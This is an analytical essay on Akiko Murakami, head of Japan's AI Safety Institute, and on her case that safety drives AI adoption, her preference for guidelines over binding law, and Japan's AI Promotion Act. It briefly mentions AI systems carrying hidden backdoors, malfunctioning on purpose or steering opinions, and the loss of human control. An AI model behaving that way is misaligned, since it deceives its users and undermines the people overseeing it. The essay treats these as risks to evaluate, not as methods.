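# Akiko Murakami on AI safety, innovation and Japan's soft-law approach

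## Murakami, her institute and the record of her views

Akiko Murakami has directed the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) since it opened in February 2024. The institute is a government body that studies and promotes ways of evaluating AI safety. Murakami, a former researcher in language technology, is also a senior data executive at the insurance group Sompo. She believes that people and companies use AI more willingly when they have some assurance that it is safe, so work on safety helps innovation. She would rather see AI governed by guidelines that the government can keep updating than by rigid law.

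Soft law means guidelines, codes and voluntary commitments that shape conduct without legal penalties. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business are an example. The communications and economy ministries first issued them in April 2024 for firms that develop, provide or use AI. The latest text as of August 2026 was version 1.2 of March 2026, according to the law firm One Asia Lawyers' newsletter on business and human rights, *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026). Hard law means binding legal rules, usually with penalties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, bans some uses of AI and places strict duties of transparency, safety and human oversight on high-risk ones. In the June slide deck *生成AIの社会的影響について* ("On the social impact of generative AI"), Murakami (2025) put the EU at one end of the scale and the United States, with its deregulation and industry-led rules, at the other. She put Japan, whose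 AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute without penalties, between them.

### From language research to insurance

Murakami joined IBM Japan's research laboratory in Tokyo in April 1999. According to *Akiko Murakami*, a short biography from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), she spent 16 years researching natural language processing (the handling of human language by computer), social analysis and text mining, then five years as an architect on Watson, IBM's AI system. In April 2021 she moved to Sompo Japan Insurance to work on its digital transformation. She became its chief digital officer a year later and its chief data officer in April 2024. In April 2025 the parent company, Sompo Holdings, made her group chief data officer.

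Murakami's account of where Japan can compete reflects her language research. At a Japan Economic Foundation roundtable in April 2024, she recalled that Japanese researchers at her former employer had a strong presence in language work, more than in other fields. She said this was because they had to think about both English and Japanese from the start, while native English speakers tended to build for English only. She also saw the language barrier as a weakness, because most Japanese users struggle to accept tools in English, even at work, and so cannot use the most advanced ones.

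Murakami's insurance job is at a firm that buys and applies AI, and some of her examples come from that work. In 2025 she argued that consumers have a right to know what AI is making decisions about them and whether those decisions are correct. The first example on her slide was the payment of insurance claims.

A deck of 1 July 2026 from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) shows that Murakami still holds three posts: the J-AISI directorship, the chief data officer's post at Sompo Japan and the group post at Sompo Holdings. Her career list of June 2025 also includes several advisory posts, among them chair of a planning subcommittee on the digital economy at Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. These roles give her first-hand knowledge of why firms hesitate over AI, but they also tie her to an employer and a business lobby with a stake in how light the rules turn out to be.

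### How J-AISI works

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the institute in December 2023, the month after Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, and it opened on 14 February 2024. Only Britain and the United States had set one up earlier. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. The July 2026 deck also uses what looks like a newer English name for the IPA, the Innovation Platform Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in J-AISI's work, along with the IPA and four national research institutes.

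An inter-ministry council led by the Cabinet Office sets government policy on AI safety, and J-AISI reports its plans and results to the council. Murakami chairs the Steering Committee, which decides the direction of the institute's own projects. According to her 2025 chart of the structure, the committee's other members come from the partner research institutes and from the ministries, at the level of section chief. She therefore has a large say in which guides J-AISI writes and which projects it runs, but ministers and the Cabinet Office decide the government's AI policy.

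The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan of 7 April 2026 for strengthening J-AISI, puts the institute's staff at 31, including people who hold other posts at the IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 200 staff, 90 of them specialists, as of September 2025, according to the draft. The Cabinet Office calls J-AISI's staff and budget overwhelmingly smaller than those of its British and American counterparts. The staff comparison holds only for Britain, since the draft's own figure for the American body, from 2024, is about 30. The budget comparison holds for both countries, since J-AISI had a supplementary budget of 380 million yen in fiscal 2024, against an initial £100 million in Britain and $10 million in the United States.

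The government has since decided to enlarge the institute. On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for a staff of 200, comparable to Britain's. The same day, a panel of the governing Liberal Democratic Party asked for a quicker first step, from 30 people to 60. The roadmap in the Cabinet Office draft reaches 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, but gives no date for 200. To speed up the expansion, the government set aside 8.8 billion yen in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, and officials were arranging for ministries to lend about 13 people for a year or two each. In *AISIの活動紹介* ("Introducing J-AISI's activities"), a deck of 21 May 2026, Murakami (2026) quoted Takaichi's instruction to aim for 200 but listed a planned expansion from 30 people to about 60, which makes 60 the working target and 200 a political goal.

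J-AISI has no regulatory powers. It cannot order a company to hand over a model for testing, stop a release or fine anyone, and companies follow its guides voluntarily.

J-AISI's technical capacity has also been thin, and the government has been its harshest critic on this point. In the same draft, the Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI lacked the research staff and resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, whereas institutes abroad had dedicated test facilities and examined the most advanced models before release. J-AISI relied on what its partners and contractors produced. For example, the National Institute of Informatics made a dataset for improving the safety of Japanese-language output, which J-AISI supplied to other countries under its own name. J-AISI also published under its own name a tool that checks automatically for harmful output, built by the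 electronics company NEC and others. It did not analyse whether AI systems contained hidden backdoors, would malfunction on purpose or could steer people's opinions. The Cabinet Office attributed all this to a shortage of people and money, and concluded that J-AISI had ended up producing only guides for companies.

Some of this was by design. In slides for an October 2024 talk, *日本のAI戦略を支えるAI安全性についてとAI Safety Instituteのご紹介* ("AI safety in support of Japan's AI strategy, and an introduction to the AI Safety Institute"), Murakami (2024) said that J-AISI did not itself do research and development. By March 2026 she was presenting a different plan, described in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート 2026年度以降の活動の方向性について* ("The direction of J-AISI's activities from fiscal 2026"; Murakami, 2026), for an institute that would develop its own measures of safety and its own ability to evaluate AI, on the British model.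 In the April draft, J-AISI would also give technical help to government investigations under the AI Promotion Act, which would bring it closer to enforcement, but as an adviser.

These limits fit awkwardly with how J-AISI describes itself. In *主催者挨拶* ("Organiser's greeting"), her opening slides for an event in May 2026, Murakami (2026) introduced it as a "public third-party body" that verifies safety and reliability from an expert and neutral standpoint. The Cabinet Office uses the same description near the start of its April draft but finds near the end that J-AISI has been unable to do evaluations itself, so for now the description is mostly an aim. This matters for her argument that safety encourages adoption, because J-AISI has so far mostly given companies advice on how to test their own systems, and a nervous buyer might reasonably want someone else's test results.

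### The sources for her views

The fullest statement of Murakami's views in her own words is the roundtable of 4 April 2024, which the Japan Economic Foundation published in the May/June issue of its magazine, *Japan SPOTLIGHT*. It is the only one of these sources in which she develops an argument over several paragraphs and responds to questions. She spoke with Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, and Chizuru Suga, an official at the economy ministry. Masakazu Toyoda, the foundation's chairman, moderated.

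The roundtable is also an edited translation. The closing credit lists the magazine's editor-in-chief, Naoyuki Haraoka, as writer and translator. In the printed text, Suga refers to the final AI Guidelines for Business as already out, but the economy ministry released them on 19 April, fifteen days after the conversation, so someone updated the text before it went to print. The roundtable is therefore good evidence of what Murakami argued but weak evidence of her exact words, and no conclusion should depend on a single English phrase.

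At the roundtable, she was careful to say in what capacity she spoke. She began one answer "from a corporate perspective", continued as executive director of J-AISI, and ended with her personal opinion. In that last part she objected to inflexible regulation and said that guidelines, not a law, would be ideal, so these views do not bind J-AISI or the government.

The rest of the record consists of slides. The deck of 17 October 2024 comes from a talk at CEATEC, a large annual technology trade show. Three more date from May, June and July 2025. The May deck, *AIのリスクと安全性* ("The risks and safety of AI") (Murakami, 2025), covers developments from the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative on advanced AI that Japan launched in 2023, to the founding of J-AISI. The June deck, subtitled "reconciling safety and innovation", is the most useful of the three for her views on regulation. The July deck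 is *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて* ("AI safety developments around the world and the AI Safety Institute") (Murakami, 2025). Her 2026 slides are a deck of 10 March for a meeting of J-AISI's working group with businesses, and two decks of 21 May for a project to build safety and security benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. The 21 May decks are the latest dated statements under her name. J-AISI issued a later deck in July 2026, but it did so as an institution, so that deck is not evidence of her personal opinion.

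Murakami's slides show which claims she presented, when, and with which definitions and figures, but not what she added aloud, how much weight she gave each point, or how she answered anyone who disagreed. They also contain small errors. The career lists in the May and July 2025 decks give April 2024 as the start of her directorship, while the June deck and the CEATEC slides give February 2024, the month J-AISI opened. February is the better date, since the roundtable introduction also gives it.

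Murakami also reuses slides, so there is less evidence than the number of decks suggests. One slide, on Japan's labour shortage and its cautious companies, has the same text in her May and June decks. Its May heading was about why AI attracts so much attention, and its June heading was about the fear of AI risk that keeps firms from adopting it. The two versions make the same argument, with a sharper heading in June. The decks are stronger evidence where they agree with the roundtable, as they do on her claim that avoiding AI out of fear is itself a risk.

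It is harder to tell whether a statement is Murakami's own view or official policy. According to a slide she showed on 10 March 2026, J-AISI would give technical support for drafting both soft and hard law, to regulate where necessary. It is safest to treat this as official policy that she presented, rather than as a change of mind about hard law, because almost the same sentence appears in the Cabinet Office's draft of four weeks later as a description of what the institute is to do. The same applies to a line in her May 2026 deck about using soft law to remove barriers to the adoption of AI. It agrees with her earlier opinion, but it appears there as part of J-AISI's revised mission.

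Murakami was deputy chair of the AI Institutional Study Group, an expert panel that the government formed under the AI Strategy Council in 2024 and whose report led to the AI Promotion Act. Kishida had set four principles for this work: the system should deal with risks while promoting innovation, be flexible enough for fast changes in technology and business, fit with international guidelines, and cover the government's own buying and use of AI. The first two are close to what Murakami had said at the roundtable that April, but the panel's conclusions cannot be assumed to be hers. The report gives the views of the panel as a whole, and the minutes do not name the speakers, so a remark in them can be attributed to her only if another document identifies her.

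## Safety as the basis for trust and use

Murakami argues for AI safety on economic grounds. Her June 2025 slides contain the argument in four steps:

1. Japan has a shrinking workforce and low labour productivity, so it needs AI.
2. Cautious companies and worried citizens are slow to use it.
3. Assured safety, explained so that ordinary people can follow it, reduces their fear.
4. Companies and citizens then use AI more, which promotes innovation.

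In this argument, Murakami treats safety as a means of increasing AI adoption. If people avoid AI mainly for reasons other than safety, safety work may still be worth doing, but it will not bring the growth in use that she expects.

### The figures on her slides

Murakami said Japan ranked last in the G7 and 23rd in the OECD for labour productivity in 2023. She gave no source and did not say whether she meant output per hour or per worker, which can give different rankings. Her argument depends only on productivity being low while the workforce shrinks. At the Japan Economic Foundation roundtable in 2024, she added that automating simple tasks, as companies had done so far, would no longer be enough.

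To show what worries citizens, she cited a survey by JIPDEC, a foundation that runs Japan's PrivacyMark certification scheme. She wrote on her slide that private use of AI is rising and that people find it useful but worry about wrong answers. This is a fair summary of the survey. According to JIPDEC's *ユーザーを意図的に誘導する「ダークパターン」、約7割が行動を控える結果に* (2025), the share of people who had used generative AI rose ten points in a year, while people of all ages worried about hallucination (false output that looks plausible) and deepfakes. JIPDEC surveyed 1,449 people aged 18 to 79 online in February 2025, as described in its *デジタル社会における消費者意識調査2025* (2025).

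For companies, she cited a January 2025 survey of 1,110 firms by JIPDEC and the research company ITR. Her slide puts the share of firms using AI at work at "more than 45%". The figure in JIPDEC (2025) is 45.0%, and it covers firms that use generative AI company-wide or in particular departments. Another 34.3% were running trials or considering it, and 14.4% left the choice to employees. These groups total 93.7%, so few firms had rejected AI outright. The worries she listed, leaks and wrong answers, appear in JIPDEC and ITR's *企業の45%が生成AIを利用、日常業務では80%超の企業が利用成果を認識* (2025), but the respondents were people who plan IT strategy or handle information security, whose jobs involve worrying about leaks.

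### Does fear keep people from using AI?

The headline findings she cited cover both worry about AI and use of it, but they do not show that the worried people were the non-users. The communications ministry asked non-users why they did not use text-generating AI, allowing more than one reason, and published the answers in its white paper *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026).

| Reason for not using it (% of non-users) | Japan | US | Germany | China |
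|---|---|---|---|---|
| No need for it in life or work | 42.4 | 47.7 | 50.9 | 24.7 |
| Do not know how to use it | 38.8 | 18.5 | 16.5 | 32.9 |
| Worry about leaks, security or safety | 10.4 | 19.9 | 16.0 | 20.5 |
| Worry about quality | 6.5 | 13.4 | 14.2 | 26.0 |
| Cost | 5.0 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 20.5 |

Japanese non-users cited worry about safety less often than non-users in any of the other three countries. They stood out for not knowing how to use AI. Cost hardly mattered. The Daiwa Institute of Research, a think tank in a securities group, had similarly concluded a year earlier, in *生成AIの進化と企業に求められる対応* (2025), that use was low in Japan mainly because people did not know how to use AI or saw no need for it. A survey by NACS, an association of consumer advisers, gives Murakami somewhat more support. *生成AIの意識調査* (2026) reported that some people held back out of worry or lack of awareness. But NACS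 questioned only 345 visitors to a public event in Tokyo, and worry and lack of awareness call for different remedies.

Use of generative AI has also grown quickly, and so has worry about it. Among people aged 20 and over, the share who had used generative AI rose from 26.7% in the ministry's fiscal 2024 survey to 52.2% in fiscal 2025 (58.8% with 15- to 19-year-olds included). Over the same year, the share of people who saw a risk rose for every item the ministry had asked about before, and fewer people answered "don't know". This fits poorly with another remark Murakami made at the roundtable, that people most fear what they do not understand and overestimate its risk. People saw more risk in AI as they became more familiar with it, though some of the increase probably came from people who previously had no opinion.

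Company figures show a similar pattern. According to the ministry, the share of Japanese respondents whose firms used generative AI in at least one task rose from 55.2% to 86.4% in a year. Only 3.5% worked at firms that banned it, against 9.1% in the United States and 7.8% in Germany. Japanese firms were more likely than American ones to have no clear policy (20.2% against 7.8%). Small and medium-sized firms banned AI less often than large firms did (1.2% against 4.5%), but 45.6% of them had no organised effort to use it, against 18.1% of large firms. Smaller firms seem to be held back more by a shortage of people and know-how than by fear. Murakami made much the same point in 2024, saying that not all companies could afford AI engineers and that a wide gap had opened between firms able to put AI into practice and the rest.

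Japanese respondents worried more than the others about leaks of company information (46.4%). Americans, Germans and Chinese worried more about accuracy, copyright, ethics and privacy, but their firms still used AI more. In January 2026 JIPDEC surveyed 1,107 Japanese companies. *AI活用成熟度は二極化、入出力データに関する課題感は導入後も継続* (2026) reports that worries about privacy and the reliability of results persisted after companies adopted AI, so many companies evidently adopt it while still worried.

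Murakami partly answers this by treating fear and ignorance as connected, and in her slides she calls for teaching the public about both the uses and the risks of AI. Such teaching would help people who do not know where to start. But if they then began using AI, it would be mainly because of the teaching and much less because of assurances that AI is safe.

A better reply, though not one Murakami makes, is that these surveys count shallow use, such as trying a chatbot once or, for a company, drafting emails with one. Fear may matter far more when a company considers letting AI deal with its customers. In the same 2026 survey, JIPDEC classed 60% of companies as still preparing to use AI as an organisation. There is also evidence that worry can stop people from using a service. In 2025, 70.6% of JIPDEC's respondents disliked handing over personal information, and about half of those had given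 up on a service because they had to register such information. In JIPDEC's *AIに頼る献立、人に頼る"推し活"* (2026), people's worries about AI centred on misinformation and missing rules, which fits Murakami's view that guidelines reassure people as guardrails do. The communications ministry also thinks that use could grow if people learned of specific applications whose risks are well managed.

Only 26.1% of Japanese respondents worked at firms where experts review an AI product before launch, compared with 52.5% in the United States and 59.0% in China, where use is higher. These figures could also support Murakami's view that safety encourages use, but the ministry thinks adoption comes first and safety work follows. It says foreign firms put AI into products for customers and developed their review systems along with those products.

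Using AI may not lead to innovation either. IPA's *DX動向2026* (2026), based on a survey from April to June 2026, found that AI was spreading through Japanese companies, but that they used it mainly to work more efficiently and had created little new value with it. In the ministry's survey, 61.6% of Japanese respondents expected AI to save working time, while 20.6% expected new business or innovation. Efficiency alone would still help with the labour shortage, so this evidence weakens her claim about innovation more than her claim that Japan needs AI.

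### "The greatest risk"

Murakami concludes from the argument that the greatest risk of AI is being too afraid to use it. The line is in her May and June 2025 slides, and she closed her July deck with it. She had made the point more cautiously at the 2024 roundtable, where she said that not using AI "may in itself be a risk" for companies and individuals, because they could fall behind competitors who did use it.

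Her reason hardly changed. She argues in the 2025 slides that a company that avoids AI cannot become more efficient, loses its competitiveness and cannot speed up innovation. This is plausible as a claim about commercial risk, at least where rivals gain from AI, but it does not work as a ranking of all the risks AI poses to people. The same June deck includes the case of a Belgian man who killed himself after talking with a chatbot for six weeks.

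### Anzen and anshin

Murakami distinguishes two Japanese words that often appear together, *anzen* (safety) and *anshin* (peace of mind). She defines *anzen* as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, following ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety in standards. She defines *anshin*, following a Japanese dictionary, as having no worry, so that the mind is at rest. She notes that *anshin* is largely subjective and concludes that people need both the technical means to use AI safely and the information to use it without worry. Her October 2024 slides included the definition of safety, and she added the contrast with *anshin* in 2025.

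Anzen involves judgement too, since someone has to decide which risks are tolerable, and the company that saves money by using a system may not be the one harmed by its mistakes. J-AISI defines safety differently from Murakami. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), AI safety covers fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and transparency includes "providing appropriate information". J-AISI therefore counts as part of safety some of the information that Murakami assigns to peace of mind. Its definition is stricter in one respect, because a system that nobody can verify would not count as safe even if it never made a mistake.

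Her example of AI deciding insurance payments shows why the difference matters. She asked how anyone could judge such a system safe, but her slide did not include an answer. Suppose an insurer's system wrongly refuses 100 out of 10,000 valid claims for storm damage. If nobody reviews the refusals, 100 customers lose money the insurer owes them, but if staff review every refusal and catch 95 of the errors, only five do. The average error rate can also hide unfairness. If 1,000 of the claims come from one group of customers and half of the wrong refusals fall on them, their error rate is 5%, against about 0.6% for everyone else. Murakami gave two real examples of such bias, a hiring filter that put women at a disadvantage and a credit check that gave a wife a lower limit than her husband despite the same income and record.

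The insurer would have to set limits for such errors, test the system on past claims, protect customers' data and keep checking results after launch to make the system safe by her definition. A customer needs to know that AI was involved, what information it used, why it refused the claim and which person can reconsider the decision to feel at ease. Murakami argues for a narrower right, for consumers to know which AI is in use and whether its judgement is correct. In the IPA's survey of 1,600 people who use AI at work, *AIの動作・分析・利用方法の説明に関するアンケート調査* (2025), respondents wanted about equally to know how the AI had reached its result and what risks it carried. Policyholders may want something different, but a short notice that "AI was used" would probably not satisfy them either.

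Customers may still feel uneasy about an accurate and fair system if the insurer sends refusals without reasons, and some will leave. This is anzen (safety) without anshin (peace of mind). It would be worse if the insurer sent warm, clear letters while its system underpaid one group, whose members would feel at ease because they could not see the pattern.

This is a serious problem for the argument that safety increases adoption by reducing fear, because false reassurance can increase use as well as true reassurance does, at least for a time. JIPDEC found in 2025 that consumers felt more comfortable about the use of their data when companies adopted privacy technology and explained it carefully. In 2026 it again found that the technology reassured people, but also that many did not understand it well. This suggests that a safeguard can reassure people who cannot judge whether it works.

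Murakami's own example provides a reply, because if customers have a right to know whether a decision is correct, reassuring them is not enough. Her slides also include the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation, so the company lost money by relying on an unsafe system. That passenger could find out that the chatbot was wrong, but someone whose insurance claim an AI system has refused often cannot tell whether the decision was correct. They need an independent test of the system, which J-AISI is not yet equipped to carry out.

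### Technical, social and severe risks

Murakami divides AI risks into technical and social ones. The technical risks include wrong judgements and answers, hallucination, bias from data or logic, and weak security. The social risks include invasion of privacy, political misuse, criminal use, concentration of power, infringement of property rights and the burden on the environment. Companies that use AI also face legal and reputational risks.

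The division is hard to apply consistently. On Murakami's June slides, the case of a man arrested for making ransomware with the help of chatbots is a social risk, while the case of three teenagers who used an AI-assisted program to break into a mobile operator's systems is a technical one. Still, the division helps show where her argument works. An insurer can test its own system for errors and bias and tell customers the results. But the victims of ransomware or a deepfake may never have used the AI system involved, so reassuring its users does not help those victims.

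The argument is least useful for severe risks from the most capable models. When the moderator of the 2024 roundtable asked about the technological singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, Murakami accepted that it was a future risk. She said that "at this point" AI had more advantages than disadvantages for companies, and moved on to the labour shortage. In May 2025 she went further, raising the misuse of AI for military, biological and chemical purposes and presenting the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by experts from around the world. She relayed its warnings that AI systems are hard to control, that even developers do not fully understand how they work, and that safety evaluation has limits. She also told researchers that the global debate had split between the "ultra-practical" and the "ultra-abstract", and that only they could close the gap.

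Murakami takes severe risks seriously, but she has not reconciled them with her claim that the greatest risk is being too afraid to use AI. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, fear of releasing it widely would be reasonable, and greater use could increase the danger. She defines AI governance as keeping risks to an acceptable minimum while getting the most value from AI. This definition allows for such cases but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable.

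Her position has a fair defence, though she has not made it herself. Most Japanese companies use AI that others have developed, and an insurer that refuses to automate claims handling does nothing to make the most capable models safer. Exaggerated fear harms such companies and protects hardly anyone. Her position is reasonable for them, but it does not address whether a developer should release a dangerous model.

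## Why she prefers guidelines to rigid law

Murakami's case for guidelines, like her case for safety, starts with a company that wants to use AI and does not know how far it can safely go. She set it out at the Japan Economic Foundation roundtable in April 2024, when the moderator asked her what regulation would be appropriate. Her answer had four steps:

1. Complete freedom to do anything with AI can make companies more afraid of it.
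2. Guidelines show them where it stops being safe, as guardrails do on a road, so they can use AI with peace of mind.
3. A law takes time to come into force, and if its rules are too inflexible they cannot keep up with the technology.
4. Ideally, then, the government would publish guidelines with its current thinking and update them as the technology changes, with business and academia keeping it informed.

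She offered the last two steps as her personal opinion. Just before them, speaking as J-AISI's director, she had said Japan would not move to major regulations that would stop innovation.

Guidelines can't do as much as the guardrail comparison suggests. A guardrail stops a car even if the driver is careless. The guidelines Murakami described are closer to a warning sign, because they warn a company that it is unsafe to go further but rely on the company to stop. The moderator had also compared AI to cars in his opening remarks, but his point was that no one doubts the need for traffic regulations.

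Japan's guidelines were quicker to produce than its AI law, but not by as much as Murakami's argument about speed might suggest. The ministries showed a draft of the AI Guidelines for Business to the AI Strategy Council at the end of 2023 and released the final text in April 2024, after consulting more than 100 experts through a mailing list. They issued version 1.01 in November 2024 and had reached version 1.2 by March 2026. The AI Promotion Act passed in May 2025, just under ten months after the AI Institutional Study Group first met, and took full effect three months later.

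The process of updating guidelines can also be less open than she hoped. Since August 2026, an expert group has been revising the section on AI risks in the AI Guidelines for Business. Over three meetings, it moved from a draft list of risks to a draft classification and then to a draft of the basic approach. But the online newspaper 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun) reported in *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) that the secretariat kept its explanatory papers for all three meetings private. This makes it hard for companies and academics outside the group to comment on the proposals.

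### Companies that ignore guidelines

Some companies will not follow voluntary guidelines. Members of the study group raised this problem at their first meeting, in August 2024, according to a summary by the chair, Yutaka Matsuo, in the minutes of the third meeting (Cabinet Office, *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨*, 2024). Murakami did not address it at the roundtable, where she mainly discussed companies that want guidance.

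A representative of Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI developer, argued at the third meeting that the market would remove unethical AI because developers care about their reputation and business customers see such AI as a commercial risk. He wanted legal regulation only where the market failed to do so.

A company can lose business if its chatbot insults customers, but this is much less likely if its AI harms people who are not its customers or who cannot detect the harm. Copyright is an example. In August 2026 a government expert panel approved draft transparency principles for companies that develop or provide generative AI. The Communist Party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, called them toothless in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026) because they had no legal force or penalties. The newspaper is partisan, but artists whose work a company has used without permission do have little leverage if the company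 ignores the principles.

### Can binding rules reassure companies too?

The first two steps in Murakami's argument support clear limits but do not show that the limits should be voluntary. At the end of the study group's third meeting, one unnamed speaker said that standards can look like tighter regulation, but that some people thought clear standards let companies do business with more confidence. Another suggested discussing regulation as a way to protect companies, and a third thought that hard law and enforcement of existing law were sometimes needed in important areas.

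If peace of mind is the goal, public opinion is another reason to have some hard law as well as guidelines. *中間とりまとめ* (February 2025), the interim report of the AI Strategy Council and the study group, cites an international survey by the consultancy KPMG. Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought that current rules and laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share among 17 countries, and 77% thought AI needed regulation. In another survey, of 4,000 people, 66% wanted stronger legal measures against the criminal use and misuse of AI, the most common request to the government.

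The best reply is that law can have the opposite effect on Japanese companies. The two panels wrote that these companies take compliance so seriously that a new regulation could make them hesitate more than necessary over research and new services. At the roundtable, Matsuo had given the example of a company that asks whether a language model trained on personal information is itself personal information. Lawyers can only say that it might be, and the project stops. He wanted the government to establish precedents so that individual managers did not have to take the responsibility.

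In Matsuo's example, the law already exists but nobody knows how it applies, which guidance can fix. A lawyer from the AI company ABEJA told the study group that people thought Japan had no rules for AI because the government had not explained how existing laws applied to it. Murakami's June 2025 slides include a case where the economy ministry did explain this, by publishing examples of unauthorised AI copies of actors' voices that might break the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. The ministry could publish the examples quickly, but they have force because they are backed by the Act, which carries up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 5 million yen.

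### The EU, the United States and Japan

In the same slides, Murakami summed up Japan's AI law as a "soft-law approach laid down in hard law" and compared it with the other two systems.

| | Her description in June 2025 | Type of law |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Strict regulation with penalties | Hard law |
| Japan | Promotion of AI without penalties | Soft law laid down in hard law |
| United States | Deregulation led by industry, in principle no regulation or penalties | Soft law |

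She explained that the EU's AI Act sorts AI into four levels of risk and also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. She expected it to apply in full from about 2026, two years after its adoption. The Act is a much better example of the delay she had complained about than Japan's own law.

Her description of the United States fits federal policy better than the country as a whole. She noted that the new administration had revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI and that Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state regulation. But Congress was considering the moratorium because states were making their own rules. California, for example, had passed laws in September 2024 on the transparency of AI-generated content and the disclosure of training data.

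### What the AI Promotion Act does

The Act passed on 28 May 2025 and took full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office. It required an AI Basic Plan and set up an AI strategy headquarters of all cabinet ministers, chaired by the prime minister. The government's English summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, justifies the law on the same grounds Murakami starts from, that Japan lags in AI and that many citizens are worried about it.

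Three provisions matter most for companies. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with national and local government measures. Under Article 16, the government collects information on AI, analyses cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights or interests, and gives companies guidance, advice and information. Neither article carries a penalty. A supplementary article requires the government to review how the law is working and act if necessary.

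Suppose a recruitment company's AI unfairly rejects women, as in one of Murakami's examples. Officials could analyse the case, ask the company for information and advise it to correct the system. If the company refused, they could not fine it or order it to stop under the Act, and would have to use another law, such as labour law.

The Act leaves the detail of good practice to guidelines, which the government must draw up in line with international norms. The government issued these in December 2025. The two panels had suggested that the guidelines cover ways to reduce inappropriate output, the sharing of information about an AI system and its risks, and appropriate transparency about training data. The AI Guidelines for Business remain in use alongside them and give developers, providers and business users ten common principles, including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability.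 Companies can therefore consult the guidelines when deciding what to do, and the Act gives the government a basis for asking about their actions.

In their report, the panels favored a law without penalties. They thought that penalties made rules more effective but could hold back the field, and that lawmakers needed time to define the rules clearly. Guidelines were quick and flexible but depended on voluntary effort. The panels thought a legal duty could influence companies even without penalties. A law could also cover foreign companies, which supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, and give the headquarters authority over ministries. The panels recommended restricting companies by law only where voluntary efforts could not be expected to work.

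The government consulted the public on the draft report for four weeks from 27 December 2024 and received 4,557 comments. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of the panels' final joint meeting, about 2,000 individuals sent most of them, largely about misinformation and regulation. Another 340 came from 38 organisations, many of which wanted to avoid excessive investigations and certification. The panels added some examples and recommendations, but officials said the substance had not changed. Respondents are not a representative sample, but their comments suggest that companies worried more than individuals about too much regulation.

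### Did Murakami change her mind?

In 2024 Murakami said that the ideal was "not a law", but a year later she presented a law as Japan's approach. The Act fits her reasons for saying this, though not her literal words. She had objected to delay and inflexible rules, and the Act contains few detailed rules that could go out of date. It leaves the detail to guidelines, as she had wanted.

In her June 2025 slides, she also called a central "control tower" for AI strategy indispensable and said that the strategy needed continuous review. The Act creates such a body, which guidelines cannot do, and requires a review. She did not treat existing law as complete either. She noted that Japan's child pornography law covered only real children, and asked whether it should be extended to AI-generated images.

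She therefore probably extended her 2024 view rather than abandoning it. The evidence is inconclusive, because she used the phrase about soft law and hard law to describe the Act and did not say whether she would have preferred to do without it, and because the words "not a law" are a translator's.

### The Air Canada case and existing law

Murakami used the Air Canada case to illustrate the risk of wrong answers and drew no conclusion from it about legislation, but it is a useful test of how much a country can do without a special AI law. The airline blamed its chatbot for giving a passenger wrong information about a discount, and argued that the passenger could have followed a link to the correct information. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument. Without needing a special AI law, it held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came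 from a fixed page or a chatbot.

The ruling would not bind a Japanese court, but Japan has general laws that could apply to a similar dispute. The two panels listed 14 kinds of AI risk and the main laws relevant to them. For false output that misleads a user, they named the Civil Code's rules on contracts and on compensation for wrongful harm. For faulty products such as self-driving cars, they named product liability and road vehicle laws, among others. They listed laws for every risk except the loss of human control over artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a human level).

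This supports Murakami's view that Japan does not need a new binding rule for every AI problem. But a law that applies to a problem may not be enough to solve it. It does little for people who cannot tell that an AI system has wronged them, as the Air Canada passenger could. Compensation also comes after the harm, which is acceptable for an airfare but not for an attack on a hospital's computers.

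### From guidelines towards penalties in 2026

The most capable models led the government to change its approach in 2026. It had adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 and published a draft revision about six months later. The draft warned of a growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to the Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The quick revision supports Murakami's view that policy has to keep up with the technology, but it also led the government back to the law.

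On 14 July, the cabinet adopted the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which has sections on leading AI governance, faster adoption and stronger development. The official overview, the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026), calls for actively adopting AI agents and for "trustworthy AI". When ministers settled the draft on 10 July, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised to actively review the AI Promotion Act and related rules so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. She also promised to strengthen J-AISI.

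A working group of seven experts began the review on 28 October. Some members said that the voluntary collection of information under Article 16 worked in some places but not in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Others pointed out that Article 16 applies to cases where harm has already occurred, and that sector laws do not cover the development and testing of models. The official minutes do not name the members who expressed these views, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026).

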